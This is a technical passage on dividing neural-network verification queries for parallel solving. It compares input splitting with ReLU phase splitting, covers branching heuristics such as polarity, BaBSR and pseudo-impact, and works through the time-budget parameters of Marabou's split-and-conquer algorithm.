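Venus, described in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020), combines input splitting with a different solver. During the run, it uses the stability ratio, which is the share of the network's ReLUs that are fixed, to decide which input to split and when to stop splitting. To choose an input, Venus tries halving each one, calculates the stability ratio in both halves, and keeps the split with the highest average. This is a form of lookahead, like the trial assignments in cube-and-conquer. It directly measures what a split should achieve, but each choice requires two bound calculations per input, or 10 for ACAS Xu and 1,568 for a digit network.

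Venus then checks whether the best cut is worth making. It gives each box the score

(r − r0) / d^(1/m),

where r is the stability ratio in the box, r0 is the ratio in the original region, d is the depth of the box in the splitting tree, and m is a setting that controls the penalty for depth. Venus makes the cut only if the average score of the two halves is higher than the score of the box.

Botoeva and colleagues set m to 20 for ACAS Xu and 4 for image networks. The improvement r − r0 must therefore grow by about 2% on ACAS Xu and about 11% on an image network to justify cutting a box at depth 2. Venus also stops cutting once the stability ratio passes a fixed limit of 0.7 for ACAS Xu or 0.4 for image networks.

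After the last cut, Venus turns each box into a mixed-integer linear program, in which a binary variable represents the phase of each undecided ReLU. While the solver works, Venus looks for dependencies between ReLUs. For example, suppose a ReLU receives a − b, where a is never negative and b is the output of an earlier ReLU. If the earlier ReLU is inactive, b is 0, so the later one must be active. Venus then adds a constraint that excludes one of the pair's four phase combinations, the one in which both are inactive. Cutting inputs can help here too, because tighter bounds reveal more dependencies.

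Botoeva and colleagues ran Venus on ACAS Xu with its dependency analysis turned off. It still solved 170 of 172 queries, while NSVerify, an older verifier that also uses mixed-integer programs but doesn't split the input region, solved 6. The researchers attribute Venus's advantage to splitting, although Venus also used other improvements.

Splitting helped little on digit images. Adding it to the basic program did not change the number of solved queries, which stayed at 98 out of 100. The average time on the images that every configuration solved rose from 38 to 43 seconds, although the total time for all 100 fell by about 16%. Adding splitting to a stronger encoding of the ReLUs increased the total time from 6,778 to 8,278 seconds.

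### Why the method fails with many inputs

If a ReLU's input is the sum of 100 network inputs, s = x1 + ... + x100, and each input lies in [−1, 1], then s ranges from −100 to 100. Splitting the range of x1 at 0 changes the range of s to [−99, 100] in one half and [−100, 99] in the other. Each range is only 1 shorter than the original and still contains both negative and positive values, so the ReLU could be active or inactive in either half.

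After further cuts, if a box takes the upper half of p inputs and the lower half of q others, s ranges from −100 + p to 100 − q. The ReLU is fixed as active only if p = 100 and as inactive only if q = 100. Cutting every input once at 0 would create 2^100 boxes, about 10^30, and fix the ReLU in only two of them. No rule for choosing which input to cut can help, because all 100 have the same influence.

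Real networks are rarely so symmetrical. If a few inputs account for most of a ReLU's range, an influence rule can find them, even among hundreds of inputs. But a small change to an image usually changes every pixel a little, and a neuron that adds up contributions from many pixels behaves much like the sum.

Wang and colleagues proved that repeated cutting always brings the bounds closer to the true range. If the verifier cuts every input range into N equal pieces, the excess width of the output bounds is at most 2Lw/N, where w is the width of the original box and L limits how fast the calculated output range can grow with the box. However, cutting each of d input ranges into N pieces makes N^d boxes. Reducing the limit on excess width tenfold therefore requires 100,000 boxes for a network with 5 inputs and 10^784 boxes for one with 784 inputs.

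How well input splitting works depends on how many inputs vary independently. If all 100 inputs in the example had to equal a single value t, then s would be 100t, and one cut at t = 0 would fix the ReLU on both sides. Wang and colleagues use this for brightness changes, which shift every pixel together, by halving all the pixel ranges at once. The two resulting boxes cover every allowed image only because the pixels move together. If the pixels could vary separately, the boxes would miss every image in which some pixels became lighter and others darker.

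In a failing run, the number of subqueries grows while the number of fixed ReLUs in each hardly changes. Suppose the verifier starts with 8 subqueries and splits each one into four whenever it times out. If none finishes, there are 8,192 subqueries after five rounds, each the result of 13 cuts. In the 100-input example, with a different input halved each time, s still has a range 187 wide in every box, and the ReLU is undecided in all of them. A user can detect this problem much sooner by comparing the number of fixed ReLUs in a subquery with the number in its parent than by waiting for the run to time out.

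Wu and colleagues found that Neurify solved some queries very quickly but few after the first 1,500 seconds. They suggest that it splits too readily, so the number of regions and solver calls grows exponentially. In their own hybrid configuration, they split inputs only for ACAS Xu and split on ReLUs for image networks.

### Boundaries that cross several inputs

Input splitting can also fail when there are only two inputs. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) describes a small network that computes the larger of x and y, both in [0, 1], as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x). The output never exceeds 1, but Neurify's bounds allow values up to 1.5.

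The second ReLU changes phase along the diagonal line y = x, while cuts in the input ranges are always horizontal or vertical, so some boxes still contain part of the diagonal however small they become. Suppose the verifier halves the range of x n times, always keeping the upper half, and leaves y in [0, 1]. The upper bound on the output is then 1 + 1/(2^n + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. For this box, four cuts are enough to prove that the output stays below 1.1, but no number of cuts proves that it is at most 1. A verifier that relies only on bounds and input cuts might therefore never finish. Split-and-conquer avoids this problem because its base solver can also split on the ReLU.

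Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, cuts along the diagonal instead. It selects an undecided ReLU, takes the linear formulas that bound its input, and divides the region where those formulas equal zero. Here, a single cut along y − x = 0 is enough to prove the property. On the ACAS Xu queries, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in about 94% of cases, including one where it needed 17,532 instead of 621,592. But DCut was faster in only about 12% of cases, because it has to solve linear programs to find the limits of each new region.

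## Splitting on ReLU phases

A verifier can also divide a query by choosing a ReLU whose phase is undecided and assuming a different phase in each subquery. For a ReLU with input x and output y, one subquery gets the constraints x ≤ 0 and y = 0, which make the ReLU inactive. The other gets x > 0 and y = x, which make it active. (Solvers based on simplex use x ≥ 0 instead of x > 0.) Any solution of the original query has the ReLU in one of these phases, so the partition is exhaustive. Each subquery has at least one fewer undecided ReLU than the original.

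### How a phase assumption spreads

The previous section used a ReLU with the input 4x1 + x2, where x1 lies in [−2, 1] and x2 in [−2, 2]. Suppose the network has two more ReLUs, and the inputs to the three are:

z1 = 4x1 + x2,  z2 = x1 + 1,  z3 = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2)

All three are undecided at first. The table shows the ranges after a split on the first ReLU.

| Variable | Original query | First ReLU inactive | First ReLU active |
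|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −2 to 1 | −2 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
| z1 | −10 to 6 | −10 to 0 | 0 to 6 |
| z2 | −1 to 2, undecided | −1 to 1.5, undecided | 0.5 to 2, active |
| z3 | −2 to 6, undecided | −1.5 to 0, inactive | −2 to 5.5, undecided |

In the inactive subquery, the assumption propagates forward, because the first ReLU outputs 0, so z3 can't be positive and the third ReLU is inactive too. In the active subquery, the assumption propagates backward to the inputs. Since 4x1 + x2 is at least 0 and x2 is at most 2, x1 must be at least −0.5. This makes z2 positive, so the second ReLU is active.

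Each subquery has one undecided ReLU left, so together they allow 2 + 2 = 4 phase combinations, compared with 8 in the original query. Cutting the range of x1 at its midpoint would leave one undecided ReLU in one half and two in the other, giving 2 + 4 = 6 combinations.

A verifier that only calculates bounds forward from the inputs would skip the backward step and not find the new limit on x1. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) count it as an advantage of input splitting that a narrower input range can tighten bounds in every layer, while a phase assumption may not improve bounds in the layers before the ReLU. They also point out that phase assumptions can conflict. If one ReLU receives x and another receives 1 − x, they can't both be inactive, so a subquery that assumes they are has no solutions. The solver will correctly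 report UNSAT, but it may take some time to find the conflict. Splitting input ranges never causes this problem, because every box of inputs contains some inputs.

How a solver stores the assumption also affects its speed. In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu and colleagues describe a preprocessing step that adds variables for the gaps between a piecewise-linear function's output and its possible values. For a ReLU, the gap y − x is never negative and is 0 in the active phase. The solver can therefore assume the active phase by setting the gap's upper bound to 0, and the inactive phase by setting the upper bound of y to 0. Neither change adds an equation, so the simplex procedure doesn't have to rebuild its internal table. Avoiding new equations cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

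### Why the two subqueries should be balanced

Wu and colleagues give an example in which splitting on one ReLU produces subqueries that take 10 and 300 seconds, and splitting on another produces subqueries that take 150 and 160 seconds. Both splits use 310 seconds of CPU time. With two workers, however, the first split takes 300 seconds of wall-clock time, because one worker is idle for 290 seconds, while the second takes 160.

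Further unbalanced splits make little difference. Suppose each split separates off a 10-second subquery and leaves the rest in one piece. Seven splits of a 310-second query then produce seven subqueries of 10 seconds and one of 240 seconds, so eight workers need 240 seconds. With even splits, they would need about 39 seconds.

A good rule for choosing the ReLU has to keep the total work low as well as divide it evenly. Two subqueries that each take as long as the original are perfectly balanced, but solving both uses twice the CPU time and gives an answer no sooner, unless one of them is SAT. As mentioned in the discussion of cube-and-conquer, Marabou often produces at least one subquery that is as hard as its parent. The rule also has to choose the ReLU before anyone knows how long either subquery will take.

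### Polarity

Wu and colleagues use polarity as a fast substitute for counting the bounds that each split would tighten. If the input to a ReLU lies in [a, b], with a below 0 and b above 0, its polarity is

p = (a + b) / (b − a).

Polarity lies between −1 and 1. It is 0 when the range is centered on 0, positive when the active side is wider, and negative when the inactive side is. If the polarity is p, the active phase covers a fraction (1 + p)/2 of the range.

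| Input range | Polarity | Share in the active phase |
|---|---|---|
| [−2, 1] | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| [−1, 9] | 0.8 | 9/10 |
| [−4, 5] | 1/9 | 5/9 |

Splitting on the ReLU with the input range [−1, 9] would leave a tenth of that range in the inactive subquery and nine tenths in the active one. The inactive subquery would probably be much easier than the original query, because the narrower range and the output of 0 tighten many other bounds. The active subquery would be almost as hard as the original. The ReLU with the range [−4, 5] is a better choice because its two phases have ranges of similar width.

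The verifier considers only the first k% of the undecided ReLUs, starting from the input side of the network, and splits on the one with polarity closest to 0. Wu and colleagues prefer early layers because more ReLUs depend on the result of the split, so forward propagation has more bounds to tighten. They set k to 5 after trying several settings on a small subset of their benchmarks. In an ACAS Xu network with all 300 ReLUs undecided, this leaves 15 candidates, all in the first hidden layer, which has 50 ReLUs.

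The three-ReLU example shows why both parts of the rule can matter:

| ReLU chosen | Polarity | Undecided if inactive | Undecided if active | Phase combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | −1/4 | 1 | 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| second | 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| third | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

Splitting on the second ReLU is unbalanced because one subquery has no undecided ReLUs left and the other has two. Splitting on the third ReLU fixes no other ReLU because it is in the last layer, where forward propagation has nothing to tighten.

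Real networks will not always follow this order, because polarity doesn't account for the size of a ReLU's range or the weights that connect the ReLU to later layers. For example, the ranges [−4, 5] and [−0.04, 0.05] have the same polarity, even though the ReLU with the second range may hardly affect the output. Polarity therefore indicates how evenly a split divides one ReLU's range, but it is only a weak indication of how much the split will simplify the query.

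### Which phase to try first

The verifier can also use polarity to decide which phase to try first. It starts with the active phase if polarity is positive and the inactive phase if polarity is negative. Wu and colleagues call this the direction heuristic. They reason that a subquery with a wider range is more likely to contain a solution.

The order in which the phases are tried matters most for SAT queries, because the search can stop as soon as any subquery is SAT. If the only counterexample is in the active phase, trying the inactive phase first wastes time. For an UNSAT query, the solver has to refute both phases, so the order should make little difference on average. With enough workers to start every subquery at once, the order of the subqueries doesn't matter, although each base solver still has to order the case splits within its own subquery.

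The same rule guides whether a solver like Reluplex repairs a violated ReLU by changing its input or its output. Suppose the input lies in [−2, 1] and the current values are −1 for the input and 1 for the output. The solver could raise the input to 1, which puts the ReLU in the active phase, or lower the output to 0, which puts it in the inactive phase. The polarity is −1/3, so the heuristic lowers the output to 0.

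Wu and colleagues found that the direction heuristic also helped slightly on UNSAT queries. They suggest that different repairs change which ReLUs the solver later splits on.

The heuristic is still a guess about where solutions are. Calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones, and a forbidden output may be possible only when a particular ReLU is in its narrower phase. A wrong guess slows the search but can't change the answer, because the solver tries the other phase later.

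### Iterative propagation

Many ReLUs in a network may have no balanced split. Wu and colleagues try to remove these before partitioning with a preprocessing method called iterative propagation, which works as follows:

1. Choose an undecided ReLU and temporarily assume the phase with the narrower range, which is probably easier to refute.
2. Run the solver on the resulting query with a short time limit.
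3. If the answer is UNSAT, permanently fix the ReLU in the other phase. If the solver runs out of time, remove the assumption and leave the ReLU undecided.
4. Do the same for the remaining undecided ReLUs.
5. If this pass fixed any ReLUs, start another. Otherwise, stop.

For the ReLU with the range [−1, 9], the solver would assume the inactive phase. If it refutes this assumption within the limit, it fixes the ReLU as active. Splitting on this ReLU instead would have given one worker a trivial subquery and another nearly all the work.

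Another pass can help because each newly fixed ReLU tightens other bounds, so the solver may now refute an assumption that timed out before. Every pass except the last fixes at least one ReLU, so the procedure always ends. (If a trial query is SAT, its solution also solves the original query. The published algorithm ignores this case because it only occurs on queries that are very easy anyway.)

Each trial is a separate query, so workers can run the trials in parallel. The main experiments allowed 2 seconds per ReLU. With 300 undecided ReLUs, one pass takes up to 600 seconds of CPU time, or 75 seconds of wall-clock time if eight workers share the trials evenly. This is a lot for a query that would otherwise take a minute. On the 42 networks for which ACAS Xu property 4 holds, iterative propagation raised the total time from 1,468 to 3,404 seconds. On one of the two taxiway networks, it reduced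 the total time on UNSAT queries from 9,027 to 5,932 seconds and allowed the solver to solve two more of them. Across all the benchmarks, the configuration with preprocessing started behind the one without it and overtook it after about 500 seconds.

A longer time limit per ReLU should fix more ReLUs but takes more time. Wu and colleagues tested this trade-off on 120 benchmarks, 40 each from ACAS Xu, the taxiway networks and the digit networks, using 32 cores and a limit of one hour per query. They compared total preprocessing and solving time on the queries that every setting solved. Longer limits kept reducing the number of undecided ReLUs, but raising the limit above 8 seconds per ReLU did not reduce total time further.

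The 8-second figure depends on the hardware. With 32 workers, a full pass over 300 ReLUs at 8 seconds each takes up to 75 seconds, as long as it would with eight workers and a 2-second limit. On a smaller machine, more preprocessing would probably stop helping at a shorter limit. The comparison also left out queries that only some settings solved, which are likely to include harder ones where more preprocessing might help.

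Marabou 2.0 still offers iterative propagation as one of seven ways to tighten bounds, but by default it uses a faster analysis that passes linear bounds through the layers.

### Other ways to choose a ReLU

Other verifiers estimate how much a split would improve the result. Bunel and colleagues rewrite the property so that it holds if the network's output is always positive, then calculate a lower bound on that output. If the bound is above 0, the property holds. Their method, BaBSR, splits on the ReLU that it expects to raise this bound most. For a ReLU whose neuron has a bias of 0, the score reduces to

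v × (−ab) / (b − a),

where [a, b] is the input range and v measures how strongly the ReLU's approximation error affects the bound on the output. The other factor is the largest gap between the ReLU and the upper line that approximates it, which the previous section introduced. If the bias isn't 0, the score has another term.

With v = 1, the scores are 0.67 for [−2, 1], 0.9 for [−1, 9] and 2.2 for [−4, 5]. Both BaBSR and polarity choose [−4, 5] but rank the other two in opposite orders. If v were 4 for the range [−1, 9] and 1 for the others, that ReLU would score 3.6 and BaBSR would choose it, despite its poor balance. BaBSR also distinguishes [−4, 5] from [−0.04, 0.05], which scores only 0.022. One backward pass through the network computes v for every ReLU, so the method is fast even on large networks.

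BaBSR mainly measures what Henriksen and Lomuscio (2021) call the direct effect of splitting a ReLU, which is to remove that ReLU's own approximation error from the output. *DEEPSPLIT*, their paper, adds an indirect effect. The split also tightens the input ranges of later ReLUs, which reduces their errors too. A ReLU's score is therefore its direct effect plus a share of the score of each later ReLU. For example, if a later ReLU's input has an upper bound of 4 and the ReLU being scored contributes an error of 1 to that bound, splitting removes a quarter of the later ReLU's range above 0, so the score increases by a quarter of the later ReLU's score.

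On a digit network with two layers of 256 ReLUs, DEEPSPLIT solved 75 queries with or without the indirect effect, but using only the direct effect took 13.6 times as long and raised the average number of branches from 8,643 to 174,040. Polarity has no term for either effect, though its restriction to early ReLUs is a rough substitute for the indirect one.

A third method uses information from the search itself. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić et al., 2022) introduced the procedure that replaced Reluplex as the one Marabou runs by default at each step of the search. The procedure assigns an error to every violated ReLU constraint and tries to reduce the total to 0, at which point it has found a solution. It repeatedly switches the assumed phase of a randomly chosen ReLU and measures how much the lowest achievable total error changes. The solver keeps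 a running average of these changes for each ReLU, called its pseudo-impact, and splits on the ReLU with the highest value. The average starts at 0 and gives equal weight to its previous value and the latest change, so changes of 4 and then 1 produce values of 2 and then 1.5.

Wu and colleagues compared pseudo-impact with the polarity rule on 990 queries for image networks, using one thread and a one-hour limit. Pseudo-impact solved 730 queries and polarity solved 711. Pseudo-impact did better on the taxiway networks, but on one digit network polarity solved 36 queries and pseudo-impact solved 31. Running both in parallel solved 742, more than either rule solved alone.

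Pseudo-impact is poorly suited to the first partition, however, because it is inaccurate early in the search, when the solver has tried few switches. Marabou therefore uses a fixed rule for the first few levels. Those levels also determine the subqueries when a verifier splits a query into jobs. Polarity needs only the initial bounds, so it is available before solving starts.

### Trying the splits before choosing

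A solver can also combine a fast score with limited lookahead. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a score similar to polarity to select ten candidates in Marabou. For each candidate, they try both phases, tighten the bounds, and then try a second split on each side. This takes about 60 rounds of bound tightening, far fewer than testing every ReLU would require. They use lookahead only for the top five levels of the search, where a bad choice affects the most subproblems.

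If a split fixes m ReLUs on one side and n on the other, its score is

m × n / (m + n + 1).

A split that fixes 9 and 1 scores about 0.8, while one that fixes 5 and 5 scores about 2.3. Like the product in cube-and-conquer, this score rewards balance, but it measures balance from the trial split's actual effect instead of estimating it from one ReLU's range.

The trials can also fix ReLUs without refuting either phase. Suppose a second ReLU's input lies in [0.5, 3] if the first ReLU is inactive and in [1, 4] if it is active. The second ReLU's input therefore lies in [0.5, 4] in the original query, so the second ReLU must be active. Iterative propagation would miss this when testing the first ReLU, because it tries only one phase and gives no information unless the solver refutes that phase. In the tests by Davis and colleagues, fixing ReLUs in this way did not change the number of solved queries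 but reduced the average time on one benchmark from 148 to 115 seconds.

Adding lookahead to BaBSR raised the number of solved queries from 30 to 47 out of 235 on a benchmark that tests whether patterns of neuron activity guarantee a classification. On digit recognition networks, the differences were small and went in both directions. Lookahead increased the time for one easy query from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, but reduced the time for a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds, including 7 seconds spent on lookahead. Neither underlying rule, BaBSR or pseudo-impact, was consistently better. On one digit network, BaBSR solved 183 queries and pseudo-impact solved 130, but on a wider one, BaBSR solved 370 and pseudo-impact solved 405.

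All these comparisons concern splits inside a search, where mostly the total work matters. For independent jobs, the length of the longest job matters too, so a rule that does well inside a search may produce a poor partition. The method of Davis and colleagues looks promising for partitioning because it favors balanced splits and concentrates on the top of the search. Five levels of splits can produce up to 32 subqueries, enough for a machine with 32 workers.

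### Choosing between inputs and ReLUs

ReLU splitting is clearly better than input splitting on networks with many inputs, because splitting one input often fixes no ReLUs. For this reason, *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) considers only ReLU splits. Bunel and colleagues add that a large network has far more undecided ReLUs than inputs, so its inputs are only a small share of the possible places to split. This second argument doesn't apply to the digit networks that Wu and colleagues tested in 2020, which have more inputs than ReLUs, but ReLU splitting still worked much better on them.

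With few inputs, the choice between ReLU splitting and input splitting is less clear, because a single cut of the input region can fix the phases of many ReLUs. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, Wu and colleagues found that both methods improved on the sequential solver and that input splitting had a small advantage.

In split-and-conquer mode, Marabou 2.0 by default divides input ranges if the network has at most ten inputs, and otherwise splits on ReLUs or other piecewise-linear functions. It therefore splits inputs for an ACAS Xu query and ReLUs for a digit-classification query.

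The number of inputs is only a rough guide to which method will work better. If a query allows only three pixels of a digit image to change, the default still counts all 784 inputs. The rule can also be wrong for small networks. *Cubing for Tuning* found that less input splitting was faster for some queries with at most 20 inputs.

DEEPSPLIT avoids a fixed threshold by scoring inputs and ReLUs on the same scale. An input has no approximation error of its own, so its score is only its indirect effect, which measures how much halving the input's range would narrow the ranges of later ReLUs. The verifier then splits the input or ReLU with the highest score. Beyond a set depth it considers only ReLUs, which guarantees that the search ends.

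## Setting time budgets and splitting again

The subqueries of one query can differ greatly in difficulty, and until a solver has tried them, it is hard to predict which ones need more splitting. Marabou's split-and-conquer mode therefore gives each subquery a time budget. If the base solver doesn't finish within the budget, the algorithm splits the subquery again and gives each new subquery a longer budget.

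### The split-and-conquer algorithm

The algorithm has four parameters:

- N0 is the number of subqueries in the first partition.
- T0 is the budget for each of those subqueries.
- N is the number of pieces the algorithm makes when a subquery times out.
- F is the factor by which the budget grows after each timeout.

The algorithm keeps a queue of pairs, each made up of a subquery and its budget. In the version that Wu and colleagues published in 2020, it works as follows:

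1. Split the original query into N0 subqueries and put each one in the queue with budget T0.
2. Take the next pair from the queue and run the base solver on the subquery for at most its budget.
3. If the answer is SAT, stop and report that the original query is SAT.
4. If the answer is UNSAT, discard the subquery.
5. If the solver times out after a budget of t seconds, split the subquery into N pieces and put each one in the queue with budget t × F.
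6. Go back to step 2 until the queue is empty, then report that the original query is UNSAT.

The solver calls don't depend on each other, so workers can take pairs from the queue and add new ones whenever they are ready. Before reporting UNSAT, a parallel version must check that no worker is still running a subquery, as well as that the queue is empty, because a running subquery may time out and its pieces would then go into the queue.

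New pairs go to the back of the queue, so the algorithm tries every subquery in the first partition before any of the smaller pieces. This helps on SAT queries because, if one of the first subqueries contains a counterexample that is easy to find, the algorithm will reach it without first finishing a harder subquery.

### From the 2019 mode to the 2020 version

The first version of Marabou, from 2019, had a simpler form of this algorithm called divide-and-conquer mode. Its queue started with only the original query, and it always split the input region. The developers tested it on four cores with a first budget of 5 seconds, four pieces per timeout and a factor of 1.5. Three of the cores were idle for the first 5 seconds because there was only one query to solve.

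The 2020 version added the first partition and the option to split on ReLUs. Wu and colleagues set N0 to the number of processors, N to 4 and F to 1.5. They set T0, the first time budget, to 0.1 seconds per ReLU, which gave 30 seconds for an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs and 10 to 40 seconds for the digit networks. They chose these values by trying many combinations in a grid search on a small subset of their benchmarks. The values are a reasonable starting point, but other networks or machines may need different ones.

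For ACAS Xu, the budgets are 30, 45, 67.5 and 101.25 seconds, and so on. After d timeouts in a row, the budget is T0 × F^d, and the timeouts have used

T0 × (F^d − 1) / (F − 1)

seconds. Ten timeouts in a row therefore use about 3,400 seconds. The tests in 2020 allowed an hour per query, so after ten timeouts the next subquery would have a budget of 1,730 seconds but only about 200 seconds left to run.

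### Why the answer is correct

A single exhaustive partition gives the right answer if the base solver is sound. To extend this to repeated splitting, we call a subquery open if it is in the queue or a worker is running it. Until the algorithm finds a SAT subquery, every solution of the original query is a solution of at least one open subquery.

The statement is true at the start because the first partition is exhaustive. When the base solver returns UNSAT, the algorithm discards a subquery that has no solutions. When the solver times out, the algorithm replaces the subquery with an exhaustive partition, so each of its solutions is a solution of one of the new pieces. If no open subqueries remain, the original query has no solution, and UNSAT is correct.

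Repeated splitting doesn't affect the argument for SAT answers, because each subquery still only adds constraints to the original query.

A time budget that is too short wastes time but can't cause a wrong answer, because the algorithm draws no conclusion from a timeout.

### Why the budgets have to grow

This argument shows that any answer the algorithm gives is correct, but not that it ever gives one. Wu and colleagues say that it always finishes if F is greater than 1 and the solver and partition meet modest assumptions, which they don't spell out. It is enough to assume that the base solver can finish any subquery of the original query within some fixed time M, however long. This is plausible for ReLU networks because the subqueries differ only in the extra limits on their variables. None has more phase combinations than the original, and each combination leaves a linear program of about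 the same size.

The budget after d timeouts in a row is T0 × F^d, which eventually reaches M if F is greater than 1. After that, no call on that branch can time out. Each branch therefore has a limited number of timeouts, and each timeout creates only N new branches, so the total number of calls is finite.

Even with this guarantee, the run may take too long to be useful. If M is one hour, T0 is 5 seconds and F is 1.5, the budget reaches M only after 17 timeouts in a row. With N = 4, a single subquery from the first partition could by then have 4^17 descendants, or about 17 billion.

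If F is 1, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the base solver needs 6 seconds to set up any subquery, and the budget is always 5 seconds. Every call times out, and the algorithm can keep halving input ranges forever. If it splits on ReLUs instead, it eventually has no undecided ReLUs left, but the solver still can't finish the remaining linear programs within 5 seconds.

The general-purpose SMT solver Z3 once had a bug of this kind. Bjorner's *Fix unsigned overflow in parallel solver conflict budget escalation* describes a parallel mode that measured budgets in conflicts (contradictions reached during the search) instead of seconds. Each worker started with a budget of 1,000 conflicts and multiplied it by 1.5 after every timeout. After about 38 increases, the budget became too large for the variable that stored it and dropped from 3.27 billion to 618 million. It then kept rising and falling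 instead of staying high, so workers looped forever on subproblems that needed a larger budget. Some problems that had previously taken less than a second never finished. The fix caps the budget at the largest value the variable can hold.

### How many calls can time out

When a call times out, the algorithm discards the solver's work. Wu and colleagues proved that if the query is UNSAT and N is at most N0, fewer than 1/N of the calls time out. With N = 4, fewer than a quarter time out.

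The proof only requires counting the calls. Let t be the number that time out. The first partition accounts for N0 calls, and each timeout adds N more. On an UNSAT query, the algorithm has to run all of them, so the total is N0 + N × t. The share that times out is

t / (N0 + N × t),

which is less than t / (N × t) = 1/N because N0 is greater than 0.

Wu and colleagues treat the calls as a tree rooted at the original query and count the root as a call that timed out, although the algorithm never runs it. Counting only the actual calls gives the same limit and shows that the limit holds even if N is larger than N0.

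The limit doesn't apply to SAT queries, because the algorithm may stop before it has run all the subqueries. For example, if the first four calls time out and the fifth finds a counterexample, 80% of the calls have timed out. The limit also doesn't apply to a run that reaches its overall timeout with subqueries still in the queue.

### How much time the timeouts waste

The theorem limits the number of calls that time out but not their share of the total solving time, because a call that times out uses its whole budget while other calls may finish almost immediately.

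Suppose N0 = 4, N = 4, T0 = 5 seconds and F = 1.5, and an UNSAT query runs on four workers as follows.

| Budget | Calls that finish | Calls that time out | CPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 3, after 2 s each | 1 | 11 s |
| 7.5 s | 3, after 3 s each | 1 | 16.5 s |
| 11.25 s | 4, after 4 s each | 0 | 16 s |

Two of the 12 calls (about 17%) time out, which is within the theorem's limit of 25%. But these two calls use 12.5 of the 43.5 CPU seconds, or 29%. If each of the other ten calls had taken only 0.1 seconds, the timeouts would have used 12.5 of 13.5 seconds, or 93%.

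The wall-clock time depends on the slowest branch. Here the first timeout comes at 5 seconds and the second at 12.5, and the last four subqueries finish at 16.5. Three workers are idle from 2 to 5 seconds and again from 8 to 12.5 seconds, because the queue is empty until the running subquery times out.

Wasting some CPU time can be worthwhile if it gives the answer sooner. Suppose the subquery that timed out after 5 seconds would have taken 20 seconds to solve without further splitting. With a first budget of 30 seconds, the run would have used only 26 CPU seconds but taken 20 seconds of wall-clock time. Splitting again uses 17.5 more CPU seconds but gives the answer 3.5 seconds sooner.

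The time wasted along any one branch is also limited. If the current call has a budget of b seconds, the earlier timeouts on its branch used less than b / (F − 1) seconds in total. That limit is 2b for F = 1.5 and b for F = 2.

### Keeping what a timed-out call has learned

By the time a base solver times out, it has usually refuted some combinations of ReLU phases. In the 2020 algorithm, the solver starts from scratch on each new piece, so it may have to refute the same combinations again.

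In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) changed Marabou so that the pieces inherit these results. The solver records phase combinations that cannot occur, called conflicts, much as a CDCL solver records clauses. A SAT solver then uses them to rule out branches or fix phases in later searches.

A conflict from a subquery is valid for all of its pieces. If a piece had a solution with the forbidden phases, that solution would also solve the larger subquery, where the solver has already ruled out any solution with those phases. But a conflict from one piece may not hold in another, because the solver may have used the limits on the first piece to find it, and the second piece covers different inputs. The method therefore passes conflicts from a subquery to its pieces, but not between pieces.

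Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on queries about a neural network meant to certify safe spacecraft docking. They used a first budget of 5 seconds and a factor of 1.5, halved the widest input range after each timeout, and allowed 1,200 seconds per query. Of the 680 queries, 189 didn't need splitting, so they couldn't benefit. On the other 491, inheriting conflicts reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds and increased the number of queries the solver finished from 489 to 491.

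This is a large improvement given that the conflicts ruled out a branch or fixed a phase only 1.7 times per query on average. A conflict that applies near the top of a search can remove a large part of it, which may explain the result. However, the docking problem has only four dimensions, so it isn't clear that the method would help as much with input splitting on larger networks.

### Choosing the four parameters

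N0 should be at least the number of workers, so that every worker has a subquery from the start. A somewhat larger N0 helps if the subqueries vary in difficulty, because a worker that finishes early can take another one without waiting for a timeout. But each additional subquery adds start-up time, since the base solver has to load it, tighten its bounds and set up the search.

The first budget, T0, should be several times longer than the start-up time. If start-up takes 4 seconds and the budget is 5, a call that times out has spent only one second searching. The right T0 also depends on the overall time limit. Under the competition's limit of 116 seconds per ACAS Xu query, a T0 of 30 seconds allows only two timeouts in a row, so the algorithm can split a hard subquery again only twice. A T0 of 5 seconds allows six.

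Because budgets are in seconds, the same settings can produce different partitions on different machines. A subquery that takes 28 seconds on one computer finishes within a 30-second budget, but on a computer 10% slower it times out and becomes four new subqueries. A budget in conflicts or search steps would avoid this, although a step can take much longer on a large network than on a small one.

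N determines how quickly one hard subquery can occupy idle workers. Suppose 64 workers are available and only one subquery is left. With N = 4, it takes three rounds of timeouts to produce 64 pieces, while with N = 64 it takes one. But a large N creates many pieces even when four would have been enough, and each has its own start-up cost. In an experiment with up to 1,000 workers, Wu and colleagues increased N slowly with the number of workers p, using

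N = 2^⌊(5 + log₂ p) / 3⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. This gives N = 4 for 4 workers, 8 for 16 workers and 16 for 1,000.

The best value of F depends on how much each split helps. Suppose a query would take 1,000 seconds without splitting. The algorithm has eight workers, starts with the whole query and a budget of 30 seconds, and splits each subquery that times out into four pieces. The table compares two values of F when each piece takes a quarter as long as the subquery it came from, and when it takes half as long.

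| Time for each piece | F | Timeouts | CPU time | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 1.5 | 5 | 1,210 s | 200 s |
| a quarter | 3 | 5 | 1,390 s | 245 s |
| half | 1.5 | 85 | 23,770 s | 3,020 s |
| half | 3 | 5 | 4,390 s | 620 s |

If splitting works well, the smaller factor is slightly better because the timeouts are shorter. If each piece still takes half as long as the query it was split from, splitting into four doubles the total work, so the algorithm should split as few times as possible. It stops after two levels with F = 3 but continues for four with F = 1.5, taking three times as long as a single worker would have taken on the original query.

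Real subqueries don't get easier at such a regular rate, but the example shows that a larger factor protects against poor splits and does little harm when the splits are good. If the factor is so large that the budget after the first timeout is several hours, though, the algorithm will almost never split a second time, and one hard subquery can delay the whole run.
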